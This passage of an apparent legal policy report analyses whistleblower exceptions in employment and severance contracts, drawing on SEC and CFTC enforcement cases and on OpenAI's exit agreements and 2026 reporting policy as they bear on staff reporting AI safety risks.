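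Employers' experience with discrimination charges supports the SEC's position. According to an article on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, when severance agreements preserved the right to file an EEOC charge but waived any money from it, very few people filed one, "as they had no financial incentive to do so". The article gives no figures, and some people may not have filed because they were satisfied with their severance. Still, it suggests that practitioners expected a waiver of money to reduce complaints.

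The text of the SEC's rule gives it weaker support. Its orders describe impediments to "participation" in the whistleblower programme, but the rule does not mention participation or awards. A judge who read the rule as narrowly as Commissioner Peirce did in the Activision Blizzard case might find that a person who can still contact the SEC has not been impeded. But the company would have to explain why it wanted the waiver, if not to keep people silent. It probably copied the waiver from a discrimination release, but that would be a poor justification. The SEC seems to have the stronger argument, but no court has decided the question.

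Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) points out that the SEC is in an awkward position because it penalizes companies for reducing the incentive to report while it has itself been paying fewer awards and denying more claims. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because Congress put the SEC in charge of deciding who has earned an award and gave employers no say.

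### What a waiver costs someone reporting an AI risk

An award waiver matters only if somebody would have paid an award. In the United States, Freshfields lists several programmes besides the SEC's:

- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission runs a similar one for derivatives markets.
- The Internal Revenue Service pays for information that leads to recovered tax.
- The Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, is building one for money laundering and sanctions violations.
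- The Justice Department has a pilot programme that pays out of assets forfeited in criminal cases.

None of these is aimed at dangerous AI models. A developer that sold a sanctioned buyer access to its model might fall under FinCEN's programme, regardless of what the model could do.

The authorities with a direct interest in AI risk do not appear to pay whistleblowers. California's SB 53, a state law on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, protects certain employees who report such risks but seems to offer them no reward. Freshfields describes the EU's whistleblower framework as relying on reporting channels and protection from retaliation instead of financial incentives, and the EU AI Office does not appear to offer awards either. In the UK, the tax authority pays some informants, but the financial regulator does not. AI safety institutes would have trouble funding awards as American agencies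 do, by giving informants a share of fines, because the institutes test models and do not collect fines.

A waiver can deprive an AI developer's employee of an award only if the facts behind her safety concern also support a claim under a programme that pays awards. The most likely such claim is that the company misled its investors.

Suppose a developer raises $500 million from private investors after telling them that tests of its next model found no serious biological weapons risk. An engineer on the testing team knows the tests found the opposite. The company lays her off and offers her $120,000 in severance under an agreement that includes Foot Locker's clause. If she gives the SEC original information that leads it to collect $30 million from the company, she would be entitled to between $3 million and $9 million. She might reasonably put the chance of that at one in twenty, which makes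 the award worth $150,000 to $450,000 to her on average, more than the severance she would get for giving it up.

If the company had told its investors the truth about the tests, the model would be just as dangerous, but there would be no securities violation and no award, so she would lose nothing by waiving one. In either case, she could report her finding to the California attorney general or the UK AI Security Institute, but neither would pay her.

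The engineer may not know which of these situations she is in, because people who test models do not usually see what the company tells investors. She has to decide whether to accept the severance within weeks. Whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI in 2024 alleged that its agreements also contained a waiver of this kind.

A broad waiver can also threaten money other than whistleblower awards. Foot Locker's clause waived "any other legal or equitable relief whatsoever" resulting from a charge or proceeding. If the engineer reported a safety problem to a state agency and her former employer retaliated by, say, withholding the rest of her severance, the employer could argue that she had waived any compensation the agency won for her. That argument might well fail, since EEOC guidance, for instance, does not allow a release of discrimination claims to cover rights that arise after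 signing. But she would have to pay a lawyer to find out, even though she was never eligible for a whistleblower award.

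## Exceptions that are too narrow or too vague: D. E. Shaw, J.P. Morgan and Trafigura

Foot Locker's agreement let former employees report to the SEC and then took away the money. Other companies wrote exceptions that never allowed a voluntary report at all, although somebody reading quickly might think they did. Three phrases cause most of the confusion:

- "As required by law" allows a disclosure only when something compels it, such as a subpoena or a court order.
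- "In response to a regulator's request" lets a person answer questions but not make the first contact.
- "As permitted by law" allows whatever some other law allows, and leaves the reader to find out what that is.

Suppose an engineer wants to email the SEC about a false statement her company made to investors. No law requires her to send the email, and the SEC has not asked her anything. A contract that allows only legally required disclosures, or only responses to regulators' questions, therefore forbids the email. A contract that allows whatever the law permits probably lets her send it, because Rule 21F-17(a) stops her employer from using the contract against her, but she would have to know about the rule to realize this.

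Regulators have repeatedly penalized companies for using the exception "as required by law", and the SEC has also penalized exceptions that let people respond to a regulator but not contact one first. It is less clear whether any regulator objects to "as permitted by law", which matters because the sample clause ends with "to the extent permitted by law".

### D. E. Shaw

D. E. Shaw, a New York investment firm with more than 750 employees, reported about $109 billion in assets in 2023. From at least August 2011 until April 2019, it required new employees to promise not to disclose confidential information without authorization, unless the disclosure was "required by any applicable law" or a court, regulator or other government body had ordered it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), the agreements had no exception for voluntary communications with SEC staff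 about possible securities violations. The exception for regulators' orders applied only if the SEC had ordered a person to disclose something, but the mention of regulators could easily have reassured somebody who wanted to contact the SEC voluntarily.

The definition of confidential information made this worse because it included anything learned on the job that "could reasonably be expected to [be] deleterious" to the firm if outsiders found out. Evidence of wrongdoing readily fits that description. At an AI developer, the same definition would cover the results of a failed safety test because they were embarrassing, even if they contained nothing a competitor could use.

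The firm also quoted part of the confidentiality clause in exit letters to investment staff in its quantitative units. The quoted passage mentioned only the exception for disclosures that the company had authorized in writing. It left out even the exception for disclosures required by law.

These problems were already known by 2023. In 2016, WilmerHale reported that SEC examiners were looking for contracts that allowed disclosure "only as required by law", citing firms for deficiencies and referring some to the SEC's enforcement division. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* (2024) lists the same wording among the terms that the SEC penalizes, because it prohibits "voluntary whistleblowing".

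D. E. Shaw's $10 million penalty covered both its confidentiality clause and releases in which about 400 departing employees declared that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. CBRE and Two Sigma used similar declarations. D. E. Shaw's employees had to sign the releases to receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. The SEC did not divide the penalty between the clause and the releases. The releases may well account for a large part of it, since the firm used them for four years longer and far more money depended on signing them.

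The SEC found that D. E. Shaw had acted "willfully". Under the standard the SEC applied, this required only that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew that it was breaking a rule. A company that copies an old template in good faith can therefore commit a willful violation.

### Why the corrective notices did not save it

D. E. Shaw had noticed the problem years earlier. On March 15, 2017, after the SEC had brought ten cases under the rule in about seven months, the firm emailed all its staff to say that no agreement or policy prohibited them from communicating directly with regulators about possible violations of law or giving them documents, and that they did not have to tell the firm if they did so. D. E. Shaw added similar wording to its employee handbook, code of ethics and internal reporting policy. Employees had to acknowledge the code and the reporting policy every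 year.

The email was a better carve-out than the sample clause. It expressly covered documents and ruled out any notice requirement. Its list of recipients also began with "any regulator", which is not obviously limited to American regulators.

The SEC found a violation anyway. It said little about why the email was insufficient, but the dates in its order suggest several reasons. Most obviously, the violation was already more than five years old when the firm sent the email. D. E. Shaw then kept using its old employment agreement for another two years. Somebody who joined in 2018 had missed the email and signed a contract that contradicted the handbook. A lawyer might have argued that the handbook prevailed, but a new employee could reasonably have assumed that the signed contract did.

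The release stayed in use even longer, until June 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. The email could not fix it, for the same reason that CBRE's carve-out had not fixed its no-complaint statement.

The firm also addressed the 2017 email only to current staff, although the confidentiality clause still bound former employees. In September 2023 it began writing to former employees who had joined after the email and left without signing a corrected agreement, and to those who had signed a release since the email. Someone who left in 2015 was in neither group and may never have heard from the firm.

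In April 2019, D. E. Shaw corrected its employment agreement by putting the permission in the contract itself, and it had nearly all of its current employees sign the new version within about five months. If the firm had done this in 2017 and fixed the release at the same time, the SEC would have had a much older and smaller case.

### Consultants at AppFolio and TransUnion

Two of the companies that settled over award waivers in September 2024 had also used "as required by law" exceptions in contracts with consultants. One of them, AppFolio, did so in 68 agreements between January 2020 and October 2023. A typical version, reproduced by the SEC, allowed disclosure "as may be required by applicable law or regulation" or under a valid order, but only as much as the law or order required. A contractor who received an order had to notify AppFolio in writing within two business days and leave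 it enough time to contest the order. The clause therefore barred contractors from telling the government anything without a subpoena.

TransUnion's three agreements, signed in 2022 and 2023, defined legally required disclosure more loosely. According to the SEC, they counted a "data request from an administrative or governmental agency" as well as a court order. This would let a consultant answer some requests that are not strictly compulsory. But the consultant first had to give TransUnion at least ten days' written notice, and still could not volunteer information.

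Both penalties also covered award waivers. If the SEC charged its usual $9,750 per agreement, the consulting contracts account for $663,000 of AppFolio's $692,250 penalty but only $29,250 of TransUnion's $312,000.

AI developers' consulting agreements deserve more attention. Some of the people best placed to find a dangerous capability are outside specialists hired for a few weeks to test a model before its release. The company's lawyers may have corrected every employee template without checking the contract those specialists sign.

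### J.P. Morgan Securities

The clearest case on response-only exceptions involved clients of J.P. Morgan Securities, a brokerage and investment advice business. The firm often asked clients to sign a release when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The SEC (2024) counted at least 362 clients who had signed since 2020, for amounts from about $1,000 to $165,000.

From March 2020 to July 2023, the release required clients to keep secret all information "relating in any way to the Account". An exception let them answer "any inquiry about this settlement" or the facts behind it from the SEC, another government body or FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organization. They could also disclose what the law required. A client who broke a separate promise not to sue or encourage others to bring proceedings risked paying damages of up to the full settlement amount.

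The exception lacked words such as "or voluntarily contacting". A client who thought her broker had cheated her, and perhaps other customers too, could discuss it with the SEC only if the SEC asked first. That reverses the usual order, since regulators need whistleblowers mainly because they do not know what to ask about.

J.P. Morgan reported some of the disputes to FINRA itself, as FINRA's rules required. The SEC said this did not "in any way mitigate" the wording. That seems right, because a firm's summary of a complaint against it may leave out documents or suspicions that the person who complained could have shared.

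Unlike D. E. Shaw's penalty, J.P. Morgan Securities' $18 million penalty was for the release alone. It came to just under $50,000 for each of the 362 clients, about five times the September 2024 rate and fifty times Foot Locker's. The number of signatures cannot account for the difference, and the SEC did not explain it. The firm's size may have mattered, since it reported $212.9 billion in assets. Penalties in the SEC's other settlements over client agreements in early September 2024 totaled only $240,000, according to the National Law Review, although some of those clients had to promise never to report the dispute to a securities regulator.

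An exception that covers only responses to agency inquiries would be particularly weak protection for reports about AI risk. An agency is unlikely to ask about an internal test it does not know exists. Even a government body that had tested the model might not think to ask whether the company had obtained a worse result earlier and set it aside.

### Trafigura and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission

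In June 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, brought its first case of this kind, against Trafigura Trading, a Houston company in one of the world's largest oil trading groups. The CFTC's Regulation 165.19(b) closely follows the SEC's rule but protects communications with CFTC staff about possible breaches of commodities law.

From July 31, 2017 to 2020, Trafigura's employment agreements and some of its separation agreements prohibited people from sharing confidential information with third parties. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Trafigura Trading LLC* (2024), the agreements had no carve-out for the CFTC or law enforcement "except to the extent required by law or court order". This wording differs from D. E. Shaw's only in detail. Like the SEC, the CFTC found that such language violates the regulation "even without any additional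 actions impeding communications", so the language was a violation whether or not the company enforced it.

Trafigura's $55 million payment is almost no guide to what a bad confidentiality clause costs, because the payment also covered trading on confidential information from an employee of a Mexican company and manipulating a fuel oil benchmark in February 2017, when Trafigura bought 3.6 million barrels in the daily trading window that set the price.

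The CFTC supported its reading with three SEC settlements, J.P. Morgan Securities, CBRE and Monolith, although D. E. Shaw would have been a much better precedent. It wrongly described the three settlements as cases about agreements with "no law enforcement carve-out". J.P. Morgan's clients could answer the SEC's questions, while CBRE and Monolith let people file charges but penalized them in other ways.

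Two CFTC commissioners objected. Mersinger (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement With Trafigura Trading*, supported the settlement as a whole but argued that a contract nobody has enforced is not an "action to impede". She cited a definition elsewhere in the CFTC's whistleblower rules, where an "action" generally means a single court or administrative proceeding. She also argued that if the agreement itself were a violation, the regulation would not need to mention "enforcing, or threatening to enforce" it.

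The definition does not fit, because the regulation lists a threat to enforce a contract as an example of an action to impede, and such a threat is not a court proceeding. Mersinger's argument about redundancy is better, but drafters often list the most obvious examples of a prohibited act without meaning to exclude the rest. Her strongest evidence is the CFTC's 2016 proposal for the regulation, which described the aim as prohibiting "the enforcement of" such clauses and did not suggest that companies had to add a carve-out. But as Mersinger acknowledges in a footnote, the same proposal mentioned the SEC's KBR settlement, in which the SEC had penalized the company for a clause's wording without any enforcement of the clause, so the CFTC evidently knew how the SEC was reading nearly identical language.

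Her complaint about lack of notice is fairer. An oil trader may not follow SEC settlements, and in seven years the CFTC had published no guidance on what it expected contracts to contain. The order is little help to drafters because, unlike the SEC's orders, it does not quote the offending clauses.

In its settlement, Trafigura agreed to state that nothing in its agreements limits complaints, "voluntary, lawful communication" or disclosures to any federal, state or local regulatory or law enforcement agency. The wording does not have to name the CFTC and is not limited to possible violations of law. Pham (2024) nonetheless complained, in *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham Regarding Settlement Order with Trafigura Trading*, that companies would now have to guess which contracts lacked "the magic words 'Commodity Futures Trading Commission.'"

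Pham also revealed that she had asked repeatedly for examples of the contracts and received two, a job offer letter and a separation agreement. The offer letter required employees to get written approval before disclosing confidential information, but it also had two savings clauses, which cancelled any term that might violate a law or regulation. As written, those clauses should have cancelled the approval requirement whenever an employee wanted to contact the CFTC. The CFTC still charged Trafigura, and its order doesn't mention the clauses.

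### Exceptions that depend on another law

An employee cannot tell what Trafigura's savings clauses or the phrase "as permitted by law" allows without knowing some other law. But the SEC has not prohibited either. None of its orders against BlueLinx, D. E. Shaw, J.P. Morgan Securities, AppFolio or TransUnion depends on the words "as permitted by law" or "to the extent permitted by law".

The closest example is BlueLinx's 2013 carve-out, which let departing employees file a charge with the SEC or another agency "if applicable law requires that Employee be permitted to do so". This is narrower than "as permitted by law", because it applies only when the law requires the company to allow the report. A report to the SEC arguably passes that test because of Rule 21F-17(a), but a warehouse worker reading a severance letter would not have known that.

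The SEC quoted the phrase but did not criticize it. Its findings concern the notice requirement and the award waiver. The replacement paragraph that BlueLinx had to adopt omits the condition, which suggests that SEC staff disliked it, but this is only an inference from their editing.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects employees' rights to organize and act together, has dealt with the problem more directly. It often has to decide whether an arbitration agreement discourages employees from filing charges with it. In Countrywide Financial, the agreement made arbitration the only remedy for certain claims, except where an agreement to arbitrate was "prohibited by law". Shawe Rosenthal's *NLRB Offers Guidance on When Arbitration Agreements Interfere with Access* explains that the NLRB found this exception too vague, because a reasonable employee does not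 have to know what the law prohibits. The NLRB had made the same point in an older decision, Ingram Book: "Rank-and-file employees do not generally carry lawbooks to work".

The NLRB has found similar fault with a savings clause that referred to claims "preempted by federal labor laws". According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the board contrasted that phrase with the clause in Briad Wenco, a 2019 case, which said that nothing in the agreement prohibited a current or former employee from filing a charge or taking part in an agency's investigation. Employees can understand that clause without legal knowledge. In an arbitration ruling that the law firm Jackson Lewis discusses, the board had left open whether a generic clause permitting the use of administrative proceedings would be enough, so it seems to have worked out its position case by case.

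The NLRB's General Counsel, its chief prosecutor, took a stricter view in guidance quoted in Stradley Ronon's *Three Practical Steps*. According to the guidance, savings clauses might clarify ambiguous terms but "would not necessarily cure overly broad provisions", and an employer could still be liable for "mixed or inconsistent messages". This describes D. E. Shaw's situation after 2017 fairly well. But the guidance was not a board ruling, and the acting General Counsel withdrew it in February 2025.

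These decisions do not bind the SEC, and they apply a different test. The NLRB considers how a reasonable employee would read an agreement, while Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits actions to impede communication with the SEC. Still, a clause too vague to make clear to employees that they can go to the NLRB is unlikely to make clear that they can go to the SEC. AI researchers may be more used to reading difficult documents than most employees, but few of them know which whistleblower statutes cover their jobs.

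A reference to other laws does no harm when it adds to a permission that is already clear. Regulatory and Compliance's *Words Matter* (2023) recommends a carve-out saying that employees are not prohibited from reporting a possible violation to a government agency, with or without notice to the company, "or from making other disclosures protected by applicable whistleblower statutes". An employee who has never heard of those statutes can still rely on the first half of the sentence. The sample clause instead grants a clear permission and then limits it by laws it does not name.

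### The circularity problem

The last six words of the sample clause, "to the extent permitted by law", could mean two quite different things.

They could mean "unless a law forbids it". An employee could then make any report that the rest of the clause covers, unless a statute or court order makes the disclosure illegal, as with classified information. This limit is reasonable, since a company cannot authorize its staff to break the law, and it is probably what most drafters intend.

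They could also mean "where a law gives employees the right to do it". In that case the sentence gives an employee no new rights, because she would have the same rights under other laws if the company deleted it.

The choice of meaning makes almost no difference for a report to the SEC about securities fraud, because no law generally forbids the report, and Section 21F and Rule 21F-17(a) protect it. A law always protects the reports the SEC cares about, which may be why it has had little reason to object to the phrase.

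There may be no such law for AI practices that are dangerous but lawful. Suppose again that a tester finds that a model helps with biological weapons, and that her company can lawfully release it. The sample clause already fails to protect her because her finding is not clearly about "a possible violation of law". Suppose also that the company deletes those words but keeps "to the extent permitted by law", and that no statute either forbids or protects taking the finding to a federal agency. Whether the law permits the disclosure then depends on whether she owes her employer a duty of confidentiality, which depends on her contract. The contract allows her to disclose whatever the law permits, so it does not settle the question.

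A judge could resolve this circularity in the tester's favour, because courts generally avoid reading a contract term in a way that makes it pointless, and they often interpret ambiguities against the party that wrote the contract. But these principles would help her only once her employer had sued her, and a cautious person would want to know the answer before sending anything.

The phrase can also cause trouble when the company may have broken the law. Suppose an engineer believes her employer deceived consumers about a model's safety and wants to tell a state agency. Her subject and recipient both fit the sample clause. But if the whistleblower laws that apply to her do not cover such a report, the employer could argue that no law "permits" it. She therefore faces two separate limits, and removing only one would not necessarily free her to speak. A new statute can fill the gap by protecting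 a particular kind of report, as California's SB 53 does for some employees, but the protection then comes from the statute, and the carve-out adds nothing.

Even wording that regulators have accepted can have this problem to a small degree. The exception in D. E. Shaw's corrected agreement covers confidential information "not otherwise protected from disclosure by any applicable law or privilege". The firm presumably had in mind material such as communications with its lawyers. But trade secret law also protects information from disclosure, and an AI developer might describe nearly all its unpublished test results as trade secrets. The SEC did not comment on this. The CFTC required Trafigura to protect "voluntary, lawful communication", which raises the same question less seriously, since Trafigura's wording separately protects disclosing information, without the word "lawful". A drafter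 worried about classified or legally privileged material can avoid the ambiguity by naming that material explicitly.

### Whether the wording keeps people silent

In all of these cases, the regulators assume that people read their contracts and hold back because of them. The SEC usually has no example to offer, but in D. E. Shaw it knew of one former employee whom the confidentiality provisions in the employment agreement and the release had "initially discouraged" from contacting it about potential violations. The CFTC found that Trafigura's wording had confused "certain current and former" employees and impeded their communications with it, but did not say how many or describe what happened to any of them. This is thin evidence, though regulators mostly hear from people who have at least partly overcome the deterrent, as the D. E. Shaw employee did.

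Academic research avoids this problem by studying behaviour that people do not have to report to a regulator. The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to conceal unlawful conduct at work. They found that reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers anonymously, revealed more negative information after the laws narrowed the agreements. This is good evidence that confidentiality terms suppress information that people would otherwise share, even anonymously. But the laws changed what employers could enforce, so the study cannot separate the effect of a contract's wording from the effect of the law behind it. Writing an anonymous review is also a much smaller step than giving a regulator a confidential test report.

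J.J. Prescott and Starr came closer to the question of what employees believe by surveying US workers about non-compete clauses, which restrict people from joining a competitor. Workers tended to think their clauses were enforceable even in states where they were not, and those who were mistaken were more likely to pass up better jobs. When the researchers told workers the actual law in an experiment, many changed their beliefs and how they expected to act, but workers still took an unenforceable clause into account when considering a new job.

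That result supports the SEC's refusal to accept D. E. Shaw's 2017 email as a cure. Telling people that a clause does not bind them seems to help, but less than removing it. The result also weakens the argument that an illegal restriction is harmless because no court would enforce it. The main reason for caution is that a non-compete clause affects a person's own career, whereas somebody considering a report to the government also has to think about retaliation, loyalty to colleagues and whether anybody will act on the information. These could easily matter more than the contract.

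Neither study compared one carve-out with another, and neither focused on AI developers. They make it plausible that "as required by law" deters some people from speaking who would speak under a clear permission, but they cannot show how many, or whether "to the extent permitted by law" deters many more. A fairly simple experiment could test this by giving AI engineers the same contract with different exceptions and asking whether it would let them report a dangerous test result to a particular agency. This would measure only how people understand the wording, but the NLRB's decisions about vague savings clauses rest on an assumption about how people understand them.

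## OpenAI's agreements and the 2024 complaint to the SEC

In 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC under its rule against impeding reports to the agency. The complaint alleged that the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements broke the rule in at least four ways. One of OpenAI's exit contracts is public, and some of the allegations fit its wording much better than others.

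### What departing staff signed

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign exit agreements since at least 2017 and estimates that over 500 people may have signed. Few outsiders knew about the terms until Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, recounts the episode in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Kokotajlo expected to lose equity that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's net worth. On May 17, Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the agreements, and Vox released the documents with a follow-up report a few days later.

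The documents include a resignation letter and a "General Release" that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff. An employee had to sign a release within 60 days of leaving to keep her vested units, a stake in the company that she had already earned, but the offer lapsed after seven days. If she signed and later broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back the equity and claim damages and legal fees. Unlike Foot Locker's former employees, who gave up rights in return for new money in the form of severance, OpenAI's signed to keep equity they already had.

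The release restricted them in several ways:

- They could not disclose "proprietary information" without the prior written consent of the chief operating officer. The definition included the company's policies, staffing and practices as well as its trade secrets.
- They could not make disparaging statements about OpenAI to "any third party" in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The clause had no end date.
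- They had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever" from everybody except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family.
- They had to notify the human resources department promptly of any court or agency order to disclose information.

But the release also had a carve-out. It still let employees file charges with state and federal agencies, and it also protected "giving information to, or fully participating in, any claim, hearing or investigation" at such an agency. It named two employment agencies but not the SEC. Because the grammar is muddled, the carve-out could be read as letting employees give information to an agency at any time, or only to an investigation that already existed. The narrower reading would exclude the tip that starts an investigation, which is much the same problem J.P. Morgan's clients had.

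Two other passages help a little. The arbitration paragraph clearly mentions "communicating with any government agencies", but it establishes only that the arbitration requirement does not prevent this. The non-disparagement paragraph preserves "protected rights" to the extent that employees cannot waive them by agreement. Like the last six words of the sample clause, this leaves the reader to find out what other laws provide. Courts often resolve such doubts against the company that wrote the contract, but OpenAI's release instructs them not to interpret it "strictly for or against any of the Parties".

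Much less is known about the confidentiality agreement that staff signed on joining, which was the one that applied to people still working at OpenAI. The release provides that this earlier agreement stays in force and is "unaffected", so the carve-out in the release does not loosen it. Kokotajlo never signed the release, but he wrote in May 2024 that he was still not completely free to speak because of what he had signed when he started.

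### The four allegations

Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who specializes in whistleblower cases, filed the complaint and followed it on July 1, 2024 with a letter to Gary Gensler, then SEC chair. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024), he explained that his firm wanted the SEC to investigate both the agreements and any misconduct that the agreements might have intimidated employees into not disclosing. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reproduces the letter's list of four violations. Kohn's firm gave the SEC copies of OpenAI's contracts, but the list does not quote them, so matching the allegations to the published release involves some guesswork. Other OpenAI agreements may have been worse.

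The letter alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses did not exempt reports of securities violations to the SEC. The most similar case is D. E. Shaw, where the fault was also a missing exception. It is a fair match, though not as close as the letter implies. OpenAI's clauses could cover such reports because accusing a company of fraud disparages it and the SEC is a third party. But D. E. Shaw's employment agreement had no exception for voluntary reports, while OpenAI's release had a muddled one, nine paragraphs before the ban on disparagement. The SEC could reasonably answer that an employee with a week to sign would not connect the two.

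The allegation about prior consent is stronger. According to the letter, employees needed the company's permission to disclose confidential information to federal authorities. The SEC penalized the same kind of requirement in KBR, where witnesses needed permission from the law department. OpenAI's former staff needed authorization from the chief operating officer. OpenAI could again point to the carve-out, which KBR's form lacked, but that defence would not work for the joining agreement, which the carve-out did not cover. If that agreement also required consent and had no carve-out of its own, it would be almost identical to KBR's form.

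The third violation the letter listed was the agreements' secrecy, for which it cited J.P. Morgan Securities. J.P. Morgan's clients had to keep quiet about everything relating to their accounts, whereas OpenAI's secrecy clause covered only the terms of the release, so the resemblance is loose. The secrecy still did damage, because a contract that impedes reports is itself evidence of a violation, and people who cannot show it to each other have trouble working out that it is unusual. One former employee wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that after OpenAI released him from the non-disparagement clause, he thought he still could not mention that it had existed. He had to ask human resources for permission.

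The last allegation was that employees had to waive whistleblower awards, as in BlueLinx, Monolith and Foot Locker. The published text supports this allegation less than the others. Under the release, the employee waives any recovery if an agency pursues claims "on Employee's behalf", a phrase from discrimination cases. Under the broader arbitration paragraph, she waives "any further monetary or other recovery from OpenAI" for taking part in an investigation. But the government pays SEC awards, not the company under investigation, so a careful reader would conclude that the employee kept her right to one.

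The SEC might not have accepted this argument. It penalized Monolith for making former employees give up "money damages" and other individual relief, which does not obviously describe an award either, and few engineers know who pays an SEC whistleblower. Still, Foot Locker's clause expressly waived "any award" and OpenAI's did not. If Kohn's clients had only the published release, their point about awards was the weakest of the four, though they may well have had other evidence.

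The letter also accused OpenAI of requiring employees to tell the company about their communications with regulators, according to Nicodemus in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*. The notice clause in OpenAI's release covers only orders. Activision Blizzard's clause also covered requests, so unlike OpenAI's, it would have covered an ordinary phone call from an investigator.

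### OpenAI's response

OpenAI had already changed some of its terms before the letter. In May 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, and the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and to release former staff from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual.

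The emails that carried out this promise were inconsistent. Former employees quoted them in comments on the LessWrong post. One email said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", while another released the recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. A recipient who had moved to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both parties, so the legal status of an email was unclear.

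She also thought that the confidentiality agreements mattered more than the much-debated non-disparagement clause. Someone released from that clause can criticize the company using public information, but a separate confidentiality agreement still stops them from revealing what they saw at work. OpenAI's reform in May 2024 therefore removed the less important obstacle for someone who wants to disclose a worrying test result.

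When the letter became public, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that the company had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The statement, which Legal Dive quotes in full, directly addresses one of the four alleged defects and relies on a policy for the other three. OpenAI did not publish that policy until October. Less than a year before the letter became public, the SEC had penalized D. E. Shaw even though it too had relied on policies to correct its contracts.

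### Grassley's questions and the SEC's silence

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had obtained a copy of the whistleblowers' letter, and his staff asked OpenAI for records twice in July. On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman and asked for answers to three questions by August 15:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
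2. How many requests had it received since the start of 2023 from employees wanting to disclose information to federal authorities, and had it allowed each disclosure?
3. How many SEC investigations had it faced in the same period, and how had they ended?

The question about requests was the cleverest because it tested whether the consent requirement operated in practice. If OpenAI had refused one request, the SEC would have had far better evidence than it usually gets in these cases. An answer of zero requests would have been harder to interpret. It could mean that people had nothing to report, reported without asking, or were deterred by the need to ask.

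No SEC action on the complaint appears to be public as of December 2026, and AIWI also found no public record of any. An SEC spokesperson told Legal Dive in 2024 that the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. According to Debevoise, the SEC reached no settlement of this kind between January 2025 and Foot Locker's in May 2026, so OpenAI did not quietly settle in that period. The matter may be closed or still open, and the lack of public action does not mean the SEC found the agreements lawful.

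A penalty would probably have been small by OpenAI's standards. If 500 people signed and the SEC had charged its September 2024 rate of $9,750 per agreement, the total would have been about $4.9 million. At Foot Locker's rate, it would have been $500,000. The remedies Kohn requested would have helped the people who signed more than a penalty, particularly a requirement to tell all current and past employees that the improper terms were void.

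### OpenAI's current policy

OpenAI's best published wording on reports to authorities is now in a company policy rather than a contract. The central sentence of its Raising Concerns Policy, revised on January 12, 2026, is "you are always free to report concerns to an outside authority" (OpenAI, 2026). Judged by the five questions, this wording is considerably better than the sample clause on some points.

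The policy applies to employees, agents, interns, the "extended workforce" and anyone else providing services to OpenAI. That probably includes an outside specialist hired to test a model. The policy mentions former employees and shareholders only in its European Union appendix, which covers them only where EU law requires it.

The document lists the SEC, two employment agencies, Congress and the California attorney general as bodies that can receive reports, along with any other "national, federal, state or local agency or governmental body" that enforces laws or has legal authority to receive reports. The word "national" suggests that foreign bodies count, and the EU appendix confirms this for "competent national or EU authorities". The United Kingdom has no appendix. A body that tests AI models but does not enforce laws, such as the UK AI Security Institute, qualifies only if some law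 authorizes it to receive reports.

The biggest improvement is in what employees may report. "Concerns" include any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The policy lists "emerging risk from new model capabilities" as an example, and says that staff can take "potentially catastrophic safety issues" to the California attorney general. It would cover the tester whose company lawfully releases a model that helps with biological weapons. She would have found it harder to report this under the previous version, in which OpenAI (2024) defined AI safety problems as violations of laws, regulations or company policies and treated objections to a product launch as a matter for the team responsible.

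Staff do not have to notify OpenAI "in advance", which is good but slightly weaker than BlueLinx's "without notice", since a contract could still require notice afterwards. A bigger problem is that the 2026 policy omits the 2024 policy's express permission to "provide documents or other information" to agencies, and its examples of misconduct include taking documents outside OpenAI's computer systems "unless protected by law". Clearly, an employee can describe a test result to an agency, but she has to find out for herself whether the law allows her to attach the report. In its announcement of the new policy, OpenAI (2026) similarly said that staff may not reveal trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures".

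**At what financial cost?** The policy does not mention awards, so it would not cancel a waiver in somebody's contract.

The value of these protections depends on whether a policy can override a contract. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among the leading AI developers, but warns that internal policies create no legally enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so. OpenAI would look very bad if it sued an employee for doing something its policy allowed, and a court would probably be unsympathetic to the company. But employees would be safer reporting to a regulator if the agreements they signed contained the same language. In 2023, the SEC penalized D. E. Shaw over agreements that lacked a whistleblower exception, even though the firm had issued a policy allowing employees to report to regulators.

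### Anthropic and other developers

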